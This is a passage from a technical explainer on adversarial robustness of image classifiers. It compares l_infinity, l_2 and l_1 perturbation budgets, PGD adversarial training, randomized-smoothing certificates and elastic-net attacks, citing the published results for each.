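- move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign;
- clip.

With the CIFAR-10 settings, ε = 8 and α = 2, a coordinate might have an original value of 120 and start at 123. If the signs in seven successive steps are +, +, +, −, +, + and +, its values are 125, 127, 128 (clipped from 129), 126, 128, 128 and 128. Mądry and colleagues kept the signs of the slopes and dropped their sizes because this makes α easier to choose. A step of 2 moves every coordinate by 2 before clipping, however steep the loss is.

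PGD may not find the worst image in the ball. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart, with angles of nearly 90 degrees between them, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only slopes will do much better, but acknowledge that a few isolated images with a far higher loss could exist where such an attack would not find them.

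### The precision of an 8-bit image

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the maximum norm by the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If two inputs differ by less than this on every coordinate, the camera or file format would have discarded the difference, so a classifier should give both the same answer. Because precision limits each coordinate separately, the changes a classifier should ignore fill an l_infinity ball. The argument is attractive because it requires no theory of what people can see.

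This argument supports only a tiny radius, however. Any two different 8-bit images differ by at least one level somewhere, so a ball with a radius below 1/255 contains no 8-bit image except the original. An attacker who has to submit an 8-bit image file therefore can't make any change within that ball. The argument applies only to attackers who can feed values between those levels directly into the network, as in the panda attack.

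An attacker can fool a network with an ordinary image file by changing each coordinate by at most one level. Xu and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that MobileNet, a small network for phones, had classified correctly. They ran the repeated sign method and rounded the results to 8 bits. The attack fooled the network on all 100 photographs, and no coordinate changed by more than 0.004, or one level.

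The customary radii are much larger than this, so they need some other justification. They are 8/255, or eight levels, on CIFAR-10 and 0.3, or 76.5 levels, on MNIST. Sensors and image files can record changes of this size. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images with changes of up to 16 levels and photographed the pages with a phone, and Inception v3 still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs.

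### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

MNIST images contain almost no grey, so Goodfellow and colleagues expected a classifier to tolerate an interval 0.5 wide, or 0.25 in each direction. Background at 0 can then rise to 0.25 and ink at 1 can fall to 0.75, which leaves a gap of 0.5. The gap shrinks to 0.4 at a radius of 0.3 and closes at 0.5, where the attacker can paint the whole image grey. Mądry and colleagues used this limit to question an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. No classifier can achieve that against a competent attacker, so the result showed only that the paper's single-step attack was weak.

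For photographs, Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 16 levels because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

Mądry and colleagues chose 0.3 for MNIST and eight levels for CIFAR-10 without giving a reason for either number. They chose the l_infinity ball because they wanted the permitted set to capture perceptual similarity, and other researchers had recently studied this ball as a natural choice. The justification had shifted from what a sensor can record to what a person would accept as the same picture. The ball was a provisional measure of this, and they called more comprehensive notions of similarity an important direction for future research.

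*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), which examines these networks, describes the choice of threat model in defences of this type as often arbitrary. It also notes that accuracy tends to drop quickly just beyond the radius used in training.

### The networks of 2017

Mądry and colleagues made this ball the usual object of study by training networks that withstood strong attacks inside it. Their adversarial training, described earlier, used PGD as the attack. The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters all over the image) followed by one large layer. They trained it against attacks with 40 steps of 0.01 at radius 0.3. They trained the main CIFAR-10 network, which was much larger, against attacks with seven steps of two levels at radius 8.

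On MNIST, the network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 93.2% of digits altered by a 40-step attack. The strongest attack in the paper took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts and succeeded if any start caused an error, which reduced accuracy to 89.3%. With ordinary training, a network of the same design correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered digits but only 6.4% of digits altered by a single sign step.

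On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained the large network in three ways and attacked each version at radius 8.

| Training images | Unaltered | One sign step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with one sign step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on single-step attacks classified images attacked that way more accurately than unaltered ones, but failed completely against PGD at the same radius. It had overfitted to the very restricted set of images that a single step produces. A robust accuracy therefore means little without knowing how thoroughly the attack searched the ball.

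PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. It also required large networks. A narrower CIFAR-10 network reached only 79.4% on unaltered images and 43.7% against 20 steps of PGD. Networks with too little capacity gave every image the same label.

Mądry and colleagues called 46% significant but far from satisfactory, and believed nobody had previously reached such levels against so broad a set of attacks. They published both networks and invited others to break them.

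### How the MNIST network learned to threshold

The MNIST network is small enough to inspect, and in an appendix Mądry and colleagues describe how it resists attack. Its first layer has 32 filters, each of which would normally combine a patch of neighbouring pixels. After PGD training, only three filters were in use, and each had a single nonzero weight, so it merely rescaled the image. The layer then subtracts a constant and replaces negative results with zero. For a pixel with value x, a filter's output is

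max(0, αx − β)

If α is positive, the output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α. A pixel that starts more than ε below this threshold stays below it, so the attacker's change never reaches the rest of the network. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.3, the attacker can raise the black background only to 0.3, and the output remains zero. Bright pixels are less protected, since lowering one from 1 to 0.7 reduces the output from 0.5α to 0.2α. The second layer receives three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

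The final layer had also changed, and it favoured some digits over others regardless of the image. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the network had become less likely to predict the digits most vulnerable to attack.

Nobody had programmed these features. When Mądry and colleagues built them into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had more success with a cruder threshold, which rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the image enters an ordinary network. It reports robustness similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' network and attributes this to the data being nearly binary. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. With a cutoff at 0.5 and a radius of 0.3, only the pixels in that middle range, about 47 of 784, can cross the cutoff,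 so rounding removes the attacker's changes to the other 737.

Xu and colleagues compared this filter with PGD training on all 10,000 MNIST test images. PGD training did better at radii of 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.4, beyond the training radius, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 14.84%, while an ordinary network with the filter in front kept 87.60%. Mądry and colleagues also saw a sharp drop soon after 0.3. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 can't cross a cutoff of 0.5 at any of these radii, which would explain why the filter held up better at 0.4.

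The filter's figures are probably too favourable, because Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the rounding. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so a gradient attack through it has no slope to follow. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* considers it very plausible that an attacker could get past such a step by substituting a usable slope when computing the gradient. The missing slope may partly explain why rounding looked strong when the hand-built thresholds failed, since max(0, αx − β) still has a slope for pixels above the threshold.

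Control of 47 pixels may be enough to do harm. Xu and colleagues tested an attack that minimises the number of changed pixels, and it fooled an ordinary MNIST network every time by changing an average of 4.7% of the image, or about 37 pixels. That attack could change any pixels, however, whereas the 47 are fixed by the image and mostly lie where a stroke fades into the background.

Thresholds offer little protection against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount, since those pixels can be pushed across any cutoff. The rounding filter left accuracy at 0% against the attack that changed 37 pixels. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, conclude that Mądry and colleagues' network overfits the l_infinity norm and is highly susceptible to l_2 and l_0 changes. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry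 Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, fooled the same network with an l_1-based attack. Mądry and colleagues had measured quite good accuracy under l_2 changes as large as 4.5, which is big enough to confuse people. But an attack can only show that a network is weaker than it seemed, so the more damaging attacks are better evidence.

The same trick works poorly on photographs, whose coordinates take values across the whole range. Suppose we round each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels. Neighbouring levels are 17 brightness steps apart, so a coordinate rounds to a different level once it is more than 8.5 steps from its original one. At a radius of 8, an attacker can therefore change the rounded level of any coordinate except those that start exactly on a level, which is true of only 16 of the 256 possible values. When Xu and colleagues tried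 this filter against the repeated sign method, accuracy rose from 8% to only 29%, even though the attack had moved no coordinate by more than about two steps. The lack of such a trick for photographs is one plausible reason why PGD training achieved so much less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

### Radii in use in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 settings are still a reference point. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can improve machine-learning methods. One of its tasks covers l_infinity robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with PGD training as one of the baselines.

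For ImageNet classifiers the usual radius is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 value. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests four existing networks at 4/255, the radius used in their adversarial training, and cites earlier benchmarking papers for this setting. It also takes more networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy at 4/255. *Generalist++* (2025) also evaluates at 4/255, to compare its method fairly with two earlier ones, but cuts the attack from ten PGD steps to three to save computation. Researchers keep using this radius largely because results at other values would be hard to compare with existing ones.

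Work on CLIP usually starts from a smaller radius. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that lie close together when a picture and a phrase match. It can classify an image without further training by finding the closest class name, and an attacker alters the pixels so that a wrong name is closest. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the attacker's budget as usually very small, for example 1/255. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also uses 1/255 by default, following previous studies, and repeats its training at 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255.

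A radius of 1/255 comes closest to the original precision argument, since in an 8-bit file it lets a value of 120 change only to 119 or 121. The papers on CLIP, however, present this radius as the custom of their field, and what counts as a large radius depends on the custom. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder, at 8/255. This is the ordinary setting for CIFAR-10, but the paper treats it as a stronger attack for supplementary tests and finds that LLaVA with the original encoder fails almost completely.

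## The Euclidean norm: the sum of squared changes

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the first adversarial images by searching for the smallest Euclidean change that would give a picture a chosen wrong label. AlexNet, an early deep network trained to classify ImageNet images, classified the altered photographs as ostriches, although a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

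An l_2 radius of ε limits the sum of the squared changes to ε². At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, the squared changes can total at most 0.25. If an attacker changes k coordinates equally, each can change by up to 0.5/√k.

| Coordinates moved | Change to each | In levels of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 127.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 12.8 |
| 3,072 | 0.009 | 2.3 |

Because each coordinate's change is squared, increasing it by a fixed amount adds more to the sum the larger the change already is. Increasing a coordinate's change from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, while increasing it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.09.

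When one coordinate has changed a lot, a small change to another adds little to the l_2 size. If one coordinate has moved by 0.5, moving another by 0.05 raises the l_2 size from 0.5 to only 0.502. The same move raises the l_1 size to 0.55 and leaves the l_infinity size at 0.5.

### Squared error and decibels

Engineers who compress or transmit images have long measured distortion by mean squared error, the average of the squared changes. It equals ||δ||_2²/n, so for images of the same size, limiting mean squared error is the same as restricting δ to an l_2 ball.

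They often convert this error into a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares it with the square of the largest valid pixel value. On a 0-to-1 scale that value is 1, and the ratio in decibels (dB) is

10 × log10(1/mean squared error) = 20 × log10(√n/||δ||_2)

A change at the edge of the Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 for CIFAR-10 has a mean squared error of 0.000081 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40.9 dB. Doubling the radius lowers the ratio by 6 dB. Moving every coordinate by 8/255, the most the usual l_infinity ball allows, gives a ratio of 30.1 dB.

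The plain signal-to-noise ratio uses the image's mean squared brightness instead of 1, so it depends on the picture. At l_2 radius 0.5, a CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5 has a ratio of 34.9 dB, and a dark one with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.1 has a ratio of 20.9 dB. Neither kind of ratio depends on where in the picture the changes fall, and images with the same squared error can look very different.

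### The search of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the solution to this problem, for an image x and a chosen wrong label:

- minimise ||δ||_2,
- such that the network gives x + δ the chosen label,
- and every coordinate of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

To solve it, they minimised the weighted sum mentioned earlier. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement, the sum is

c × ||δ||_2² + loss(x + δ)

where the loss is small when the network favours the chosen label. If c is very large, the best δ is close to zero and the label stays right. If c is very small, the label changes but the image moves farther than it needs to. The best c lies between these extremes. At each value they tried, Szegedy and colleagues ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent slopes, in a version that respects the valid pixel range.

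The squared norm suits this kind of optimiser. Its slope along coordinate i is 2δ_i, so it pushes every coordinate back towards its original value in proportion to how far that coordinate has moved. The l_infinity norm pushes back only the coordinate that has moved the most.

The method may miss the true minimum because the loss of a deep network isn't convex. If the loss were convex, meaning that it had a single valley, the method would find that minimum.

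Szegedy and colleagues reported these distances as a distortion, the square root of the mean squared change. Taking the mean over the n coordinates makes images of different sizes comparable. On MNIST the average distortion ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, depending on the classifier. For AlexNet it was 0.0065 over 64 photographs, or about 1.7 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Multiplying by √n gives l_2 sizes of 1.6 to 3.9 for the digits and about 2.5 for the photographs, which have 150,528 coordinates each. The l_2 change for the photographs was therefore within the range for the digits, but it was spread over 192 times as many coordinates.

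Random changes did far less harm. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, the whole range from black to white. People could barely read the results, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly, compared with none of the adversarial digits. A network can therefore tolerate a great deal of random noise and still be fooled by a tiny change in the right direction. The Gaussian-noise certificates use this tolerance to protect against such tiny changes.

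### Turning the axes

These certificates depend on the fact that rotating the coordinates leaves the l_2 ball unchanged, which is true of no other l_p ball. Rotating the coordinates means describing the same image by different numbers, such as replacing the brightnesses a and b of two neighbouring pixels with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The squares of the new numbers add up to a² + b², so the l_2 size of any change stays the same. Turning the picture on its side is a different operation, which only moves pixels to new positions and so preserves every l_p size.

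For any p other than 2, rotating a change can alter its l_p size. A change of 1 in a single coordinate has size 1 under every p. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a change of 0.707 in each of two coordinates, with l_p size 2^(1/p − 1/2). This equals 1 only at p = 2. At p = 1 it is 1.41, so a change on the edge of the l_1 ball lands outside it after the rotation. At p = infinity it is 0.71. The same example works in n dimensions if the rotation leaves the other coordinates unchanged.

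Gaussian noise has the same symmetry. If each coordinate receives independent noise z_i with standard deviation σ, the probability density of the whole perturbation is the product of n bell curves. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the density is proportional to

exp(−(z_1² + z_2² + … + z_n²)/(2σ²))

The probability density of the noise depends only on the noise's l_2 size, so it favours no direction. When an attacker moves an image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies around it also moves by δ, and the overlap between the old and new clouds depends only on ||δ||_2.

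### From noisy copies to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used this symmetry to prove a guarantee for any image classifier, however large or irregular. They start from a base classifier f, usually a neural network, and build a smoothed classifier g. To label an image x, g considers all copies of x with Gaussian noise added and returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g returns the same label for every image within an l_2 distance of

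R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since 99% of the curve lies below 2.326, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.653, or 1.16.

With two labels, the proof works by finding the most fragile classifier that fits the probabilities. Suppose f answers "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies, and the attacker wants to move the image in the direction of δ. The 1% of wrong answers can lie anywhere, but they do the most damage if they all lie at the far end in the direction of δ, behind a flat boundary perpendicular to it, because the shift moves the cloud of noisy copies directly towards them. Along that direction the noise is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a boundary that cuts off 1% of it is 2.326σ from x. Moving the image by 0.58,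 half of R, still leaves 88% of the copies on the "cat" side. Moving it by 1.16 puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary and ties the vote. Every other classifier with the same probabilities keeps at least as many "cat" answers after the same shift.

The same fragile classifier shows that the formula can't be improved. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier that matches the observed probabilities but whose smoothed version gives a different answer at x + δ. So without knowing more about f, the changes we can prove safe form exactly an l_2 ball. The noise determines the shape of this ball, so Cohen and colleagues didn't need to argue that Euclidean distance matches human vision.

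If f is linear, smoothing does not change its predictions, and R equals the distance |w·x + b|/||w||_2 from x to the decision boundary. For a deep network, the distance from x to g's decision boundary may be larger than R.

### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
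2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, set p_B to 1 minus the bound and return the label with its radius, which simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

The bound of 0.99 in the example above requires about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to receive the candidate label. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 receive that label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. With 1,000 copies, the limit would be about 2.5σ. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a graphics card of the time.

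Cohen and colleagues reported the following ImageNet results for the best σ at each radius, when no other certified defence had yet proved practical on that dataset.

| l_2 radius | σ | Correct and certified | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

To convey the scale, they note that a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 levels on one pixel, 80 on ten, 25 on a hundred or 8 on a thousand. (The figures count each pixel as a single coordinate.)

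The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has an l_2 size of about σ√n, or 194, while the guarantee covers changes of size 1 or 2. An ordinary network performs badly on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. A larger σ extends the guaranteed radius but hides more of the picture, which explains the fall in the last column.

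The formula for R does not include n, but larger images can tolerate more noise. A 224-pixel photograph remains recognisable at a noise level that obscures a 56-pixel version, for the same reason that averaging blocks of copied pixels made enlarged images more robust. One can therefore use a larger σ at higher resolution and certify a larger l_2 radius.

### What the radius guarantees for each pixel

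An l_2 certificate of radius R also covers any change of at most R/√n on each of an image's n coordinates, because the l_2 norm of such a change is at most R. For the radius of 1.16, this limit is 0.021 on CIFAR-10, or about 5.3 of 255 levels. On an ImageNet image of 150,528 coordinates, it is 0.003, or 0.76 of a level.

A guarantee of less than one level is useless for ordinary 8-bit image files, because their pixel values change only in whole levels. To cover the customary ImageNet l_∞ radius of 4/255, the l_2 radius would need to be 6.1. Certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.6, more than the distance from black to white, even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label.

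### Why other noise does not help for large p

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees for other l_p balls. In 2020, three groups showed that this is largely untrue for p above 2, especially for the maximum norm.

The result of Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, covers noise that is drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, with mean zero and variance σ². If p_A is at least one half, the largest l_p radius that such noise can certify for every classifier with the given probabilities is at most

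σ/(2√2 × n^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)

For the maximum norm, the bound shrinks as 1/√n, as in the Gaussian conversion. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, it is about three times the Gaussian radius. At these probabilities, independent noise with σ = 0.5, whatever its distribution, cannot guarantee robustness to changes of more than about 16 levels per coordinate on CIFAR-10 or 2.3 on ImageNet.

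The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all coordinates. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, whose standard deviation is σ√n. If an attacker raises every coordinate by an amount a, the sum rises by a × n. This shift matches the standard deviation when a is about σ/√n, whatever the distribution of the noise on each coordinate. The same calculation explains why a linear classifier with equal weights was so vulnerable under l_infinity.

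As p_A approaches 1, this bound rises much faster than the Gaussian radius, so another kind of noise might certify a larger radius. Kumar and colleagues mostly ruled this out for generalised Gaussian noise, whose density on each coordinate is proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q) with q at least 1. Laplace noise has q = 1, Gaussian noise has q = 2, and the noise approaches uniform as q grows. Unless p_A or p_B is extremely close to 0 or 1, no noise in this family improves on the Gaussian radius by more than a constant factor. On CIFAR-10, the choice of q also made almost no difference to how often the network answered correctly under noise of a given σ, so changing the shape of the noise doesn't let the network tolerate a larger σ.

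Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. They considered any noise that protects every base classifier within an l_p radius ε, on all images where the top label's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than some gap. For p above 2, the variance of such noise must grow in proportion to ε² × n^(1 − 2/p) on at least 99% of the coordinates. For the maximum norm, this means the standard deviation must grow as √n. Because pixel values stay between 0 and 1, the noise hides the picture when the image is large enough.

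The theorem of Blum and colleagues is much more accurate about how fast the required noise grows than about how much is required. For an l_infinity radius of 4/255 on ImageNet and a gap of 0.5, it gives a lower bound of only about 0.3 on the root-mean-square noise per coordinate, while Gaussian noise needs about 9. They nevertheless conclude that certifying an l_2 radius and dividing it by √n is almost the best that random noise can do for l_infinity.

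The broadest of the three results comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. It covers any scheme of random noise, even one that uses a different distribution for each image, provided that it meets two conditions:

- if the base classifier gives a label with probability somewhat above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same within radius ε;
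- for any two images at least 1 apart in the chosen norm, some base classifier gives noticeably different probabilities under their two noise distributions.

The second condition is mild, since without it the noise would make some well-separated images indistinguishable. For fixed settings of "somewhat" and "noticeably", with the first small enough relative to the second, ε can be at most a constant times n^(1/p − 1/2) for p above 2. At p = 1 and p = 2, it can't grow with n. Gaussian noise achieves these rates for every p from 1 to infinity. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, noise with spherical contours also certified l_infinity robustness better than noise with cubical ones, and for l_2 no other spherical noise did better than Gaussian noise.

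These theorems rule out only proofs of l_infinity robustness that rely on how often each label appears under noise, so a classifier may still be robust to l_infinity changes. More information about the classifier can yield a larger radius. Yang and colleagues mention one algorithm that uses such information, but it was 100 times slower than theirs. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points to double sampling, which also measures the label's probability under a second noise distribution. The theorem of Yang and colleagues is for two classes, so it might not apply to a method that used the probabilities of many classes jointly, though current methods use only the top two.

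Claims that high dimension weakens the l_2 certificate itself depend on how the noise is scaled. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the l_2 radius that multiplies 5/√n by the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√n, so the factors of √n cancel and the limit is about 5σ at any image size. The limit shrinks with n only if the total length of the noise stays fixed.

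### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on noise-based certificates puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. It removes the noise from each copy, so an existing network can classify the result without training on noisy images. The proof still holds because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, and the denoiser and network together count as one. The usual denoiser is a diffusion model, an image generator trained to estimate the noise in an image.

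Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that at high noise levels the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on, because a denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the l_2 distance between original and denoised versions rose clearly with σ. They address this with a method similar to adversarial training. Starting from random noise, they take PGD-like steps towards noise whose denoised result most misleads the classifier, then train the classifier on that result. They claim the best certified l_2 accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

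*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It reports that certification is nearly ten times as fast as with standard smoothing, and that certified accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Another approach avoids noise by limiting how quickly the network's scores can change. If a two-class score f(x) changes by at most K for each unit of l_2 distance, its sign can't change within a distance |f(x)|/K of x. This guarantee is certain, whereas sampling noisy copies leaves a small chance of error. Multiplying the limits on how quickly each layer's output can change gives K for the whole network, but the product is often so large that the certified radius is tiny.

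*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the product at 1 by building the network from layers that never lengthen an l_2 change. Its main layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers and so preserve its l_2 size exactly. Ordinary training steps would make these matrices no longer orthogonal, so each update multiplies the matrix by a rotation instead. Computing that rotation exactly is slow, but the steps are small enough for a short approximation to work. Once per pass through the training data, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

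Layers that combine neighbouring pixels were harder to design. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves every l_2 distance only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

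With this design, Hu and colleagues trained networks of one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. They claim that their networks have the best certified l_2 accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and improve on earlier ones by up to 8% on ImageNet at radius 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224-pixel colour photograph, is still only 0.66 of a brightness level per coordinate.

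## The l_1 norm: a total budget for all pixels

Mądry and colleagues invited attacks on their MNIST network that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, the radius used in training. Sharma and Chen dropped that limit and looked for images whose total change was small. They used the elastic-net attack, which penalises both the l_1 and the l_2 size of a change. Chen, Sharma and colleagues had already tried it on undefended networks in *EAD* (2017).

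Sharma and Chen took 1,000 random test digits, altered each one to fool three ordinary networks of the same architecture, and then tested the results on the defended network, which they hadn't used to design the changes. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, an effect known as transfer. A setting called confidence controls how far the wrong digit's score must lead on the ordinary networks. Raising it makes the changes larger and usually more likely to transfer.

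| Attack (any wrong digit counts) | Confidence | Success | Mean l_1 | Mean l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net | 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 0.97 |
| Elastic-net | 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 1.00 |
| Carlini and Wagner, l_2 penalty only | 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 0.76 |
| Carlini and Wagner, l_2 penalty only | 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 0.94 |
| PGD, l_infinity radius 0.8 | none | 99.9% | 270.5 | 0.80 |

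The elastic-net attack also produced a specific wrong digit on up to 98.5% of images. When the attack was designed using only one ordinary network, it needed a confidence setting of 70 to reach 94.7% on the easier task of producing any wrong digit.

These results are consistent with the 89% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had measured, because that figure covers changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, while the largest pixel change in the successful elastic-net attacks averaged 0.8 to 1.0. The attack showed that training against small changes across the whole image had not made the network robust to large changes in a few places. A larger training radius did not fix this. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network at radius 0.4, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.2% to 11.35%. That is the share of 1s in the test set, so the network had probably learned to classify every image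 as a 1.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that MNIST networks trained against l_infinity changes give misleading slopes to attacks in other norms. The thresholds described earlier may explain why. A background pixel below the threshold has a slope of zero, so an attack that follows slopes leaves it unchanged. Transfer also avoids this problem, because ordinary networks have no such flat regions.

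Sharma and Chen also argued that the maximum norm is a poor measure of visible distortion, because their images looked cleaner than PGD images with the same largest change. Their evidence is thin because they judged the pictures themselves and compared elastic-net images at confidence 10, which fool the network 40% of the time, with PGD images at radius 0.8, which almost always fool it. Still, when the two attacks succeed nearly equally often, PGD changes the image by almost five times as much in total.

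### What the total can buy

With an l_1 radius of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker could use the whole budget by moving four coordinates across the full range from 0 to 1, but not by changing fewer. The smallest change an 8-bit file can record is one level, or 1/255, so the attacker could instead change 1,020 coordinates by one level each, about a third of the image's 3,072. If the attacker spread the budget evenly over all the coordinates, each would move by about a third of a level, and rounding to whole levels would restore the original image.

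The usual radius of 12 allows 3,060 one-level changes, 12 fewer than the image's 3,072 coordinates. On an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 20 allows 5,100 such changes, enough for about 3.4% of the coordinates.

Unlike the l_2 norm, the l_1 norm counts every unit of change equally. The attacker therefore gains nothing by spreading the change across coordinates, unless the network's response to a coordinate weakens as the coordinate moves or the coordinate reaches 0 or 1.

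### Why few coordinates change

The elastic-net attack minimises

weight × loss + β × ||δ||_1 + ||δ||_2²

where the loss is small when the network favours the wrong class. Consider a single coordinate near its original value. The slope of the squared term shrinks with δ_i, so very small changes cost almost nothing. With only this penalty, nearly every coordinate that affects the loss moves a little. The slope of the l_1 term is β however small the change. A coordinate therefore leaves its original value only if moving it lowers the weighted loss by more than β per unit.

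Chen and colleagues enforce this with an extra operation after each ordinary step. If a coordinate lies within β of its original value, the attack resets it to that value, so many coordinates end up unchanged. Otherwise, the attack moves the coordinate β closer to its original value and clips the result to the valid range. Suppose β is 0.01 and a coordinate started at 0.5. A proposed value of 0.507 returns to 0.5, whereas 0.53 becomes 0.52.

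The effect of the l_1 penalty depends on the optimisation method. Carlini and Wagner kept their images within the valid range by writing each pixel value as a smooth function of a new variable. When Chen and colleagues tried this with the l_1 penalty, changing the penalty's weight, β, made little difference to the images.

On the defended MNIST network, a stronger l_1 penalty helped the attack most when the changes were small. At confidence 10, raising the penalty weight β from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the success rate from 5.7% to 39.9%, while the mean l_1 size fell from 23.5 to 19.2. At confidence 50, the success rate was about 99% for every β tested.

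Attacks with a fixed l_1 radius favour changing few coordinates because putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight changes a linear score the most. On a deep network, following this rule would move only one coordinate per step, which is too slow for an attack limited to perhaps 100 steps. Tramèr and Boneh's attack, SLIDE, instead moves the coordinates with the steepest slopes by equal amounts, usually the top 1%, or about 31 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. It then returns the image to the l_1 ball.

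### Room to move

The valid pixel range gives a better reason to move several coordinates. Croce and Hein worked out the best step for a linear score when no coordinate may pass 0 or 1. The attacker takes the coordinates in order of slope size, largest first, and moves each as far as the range allows until the budget runs out.

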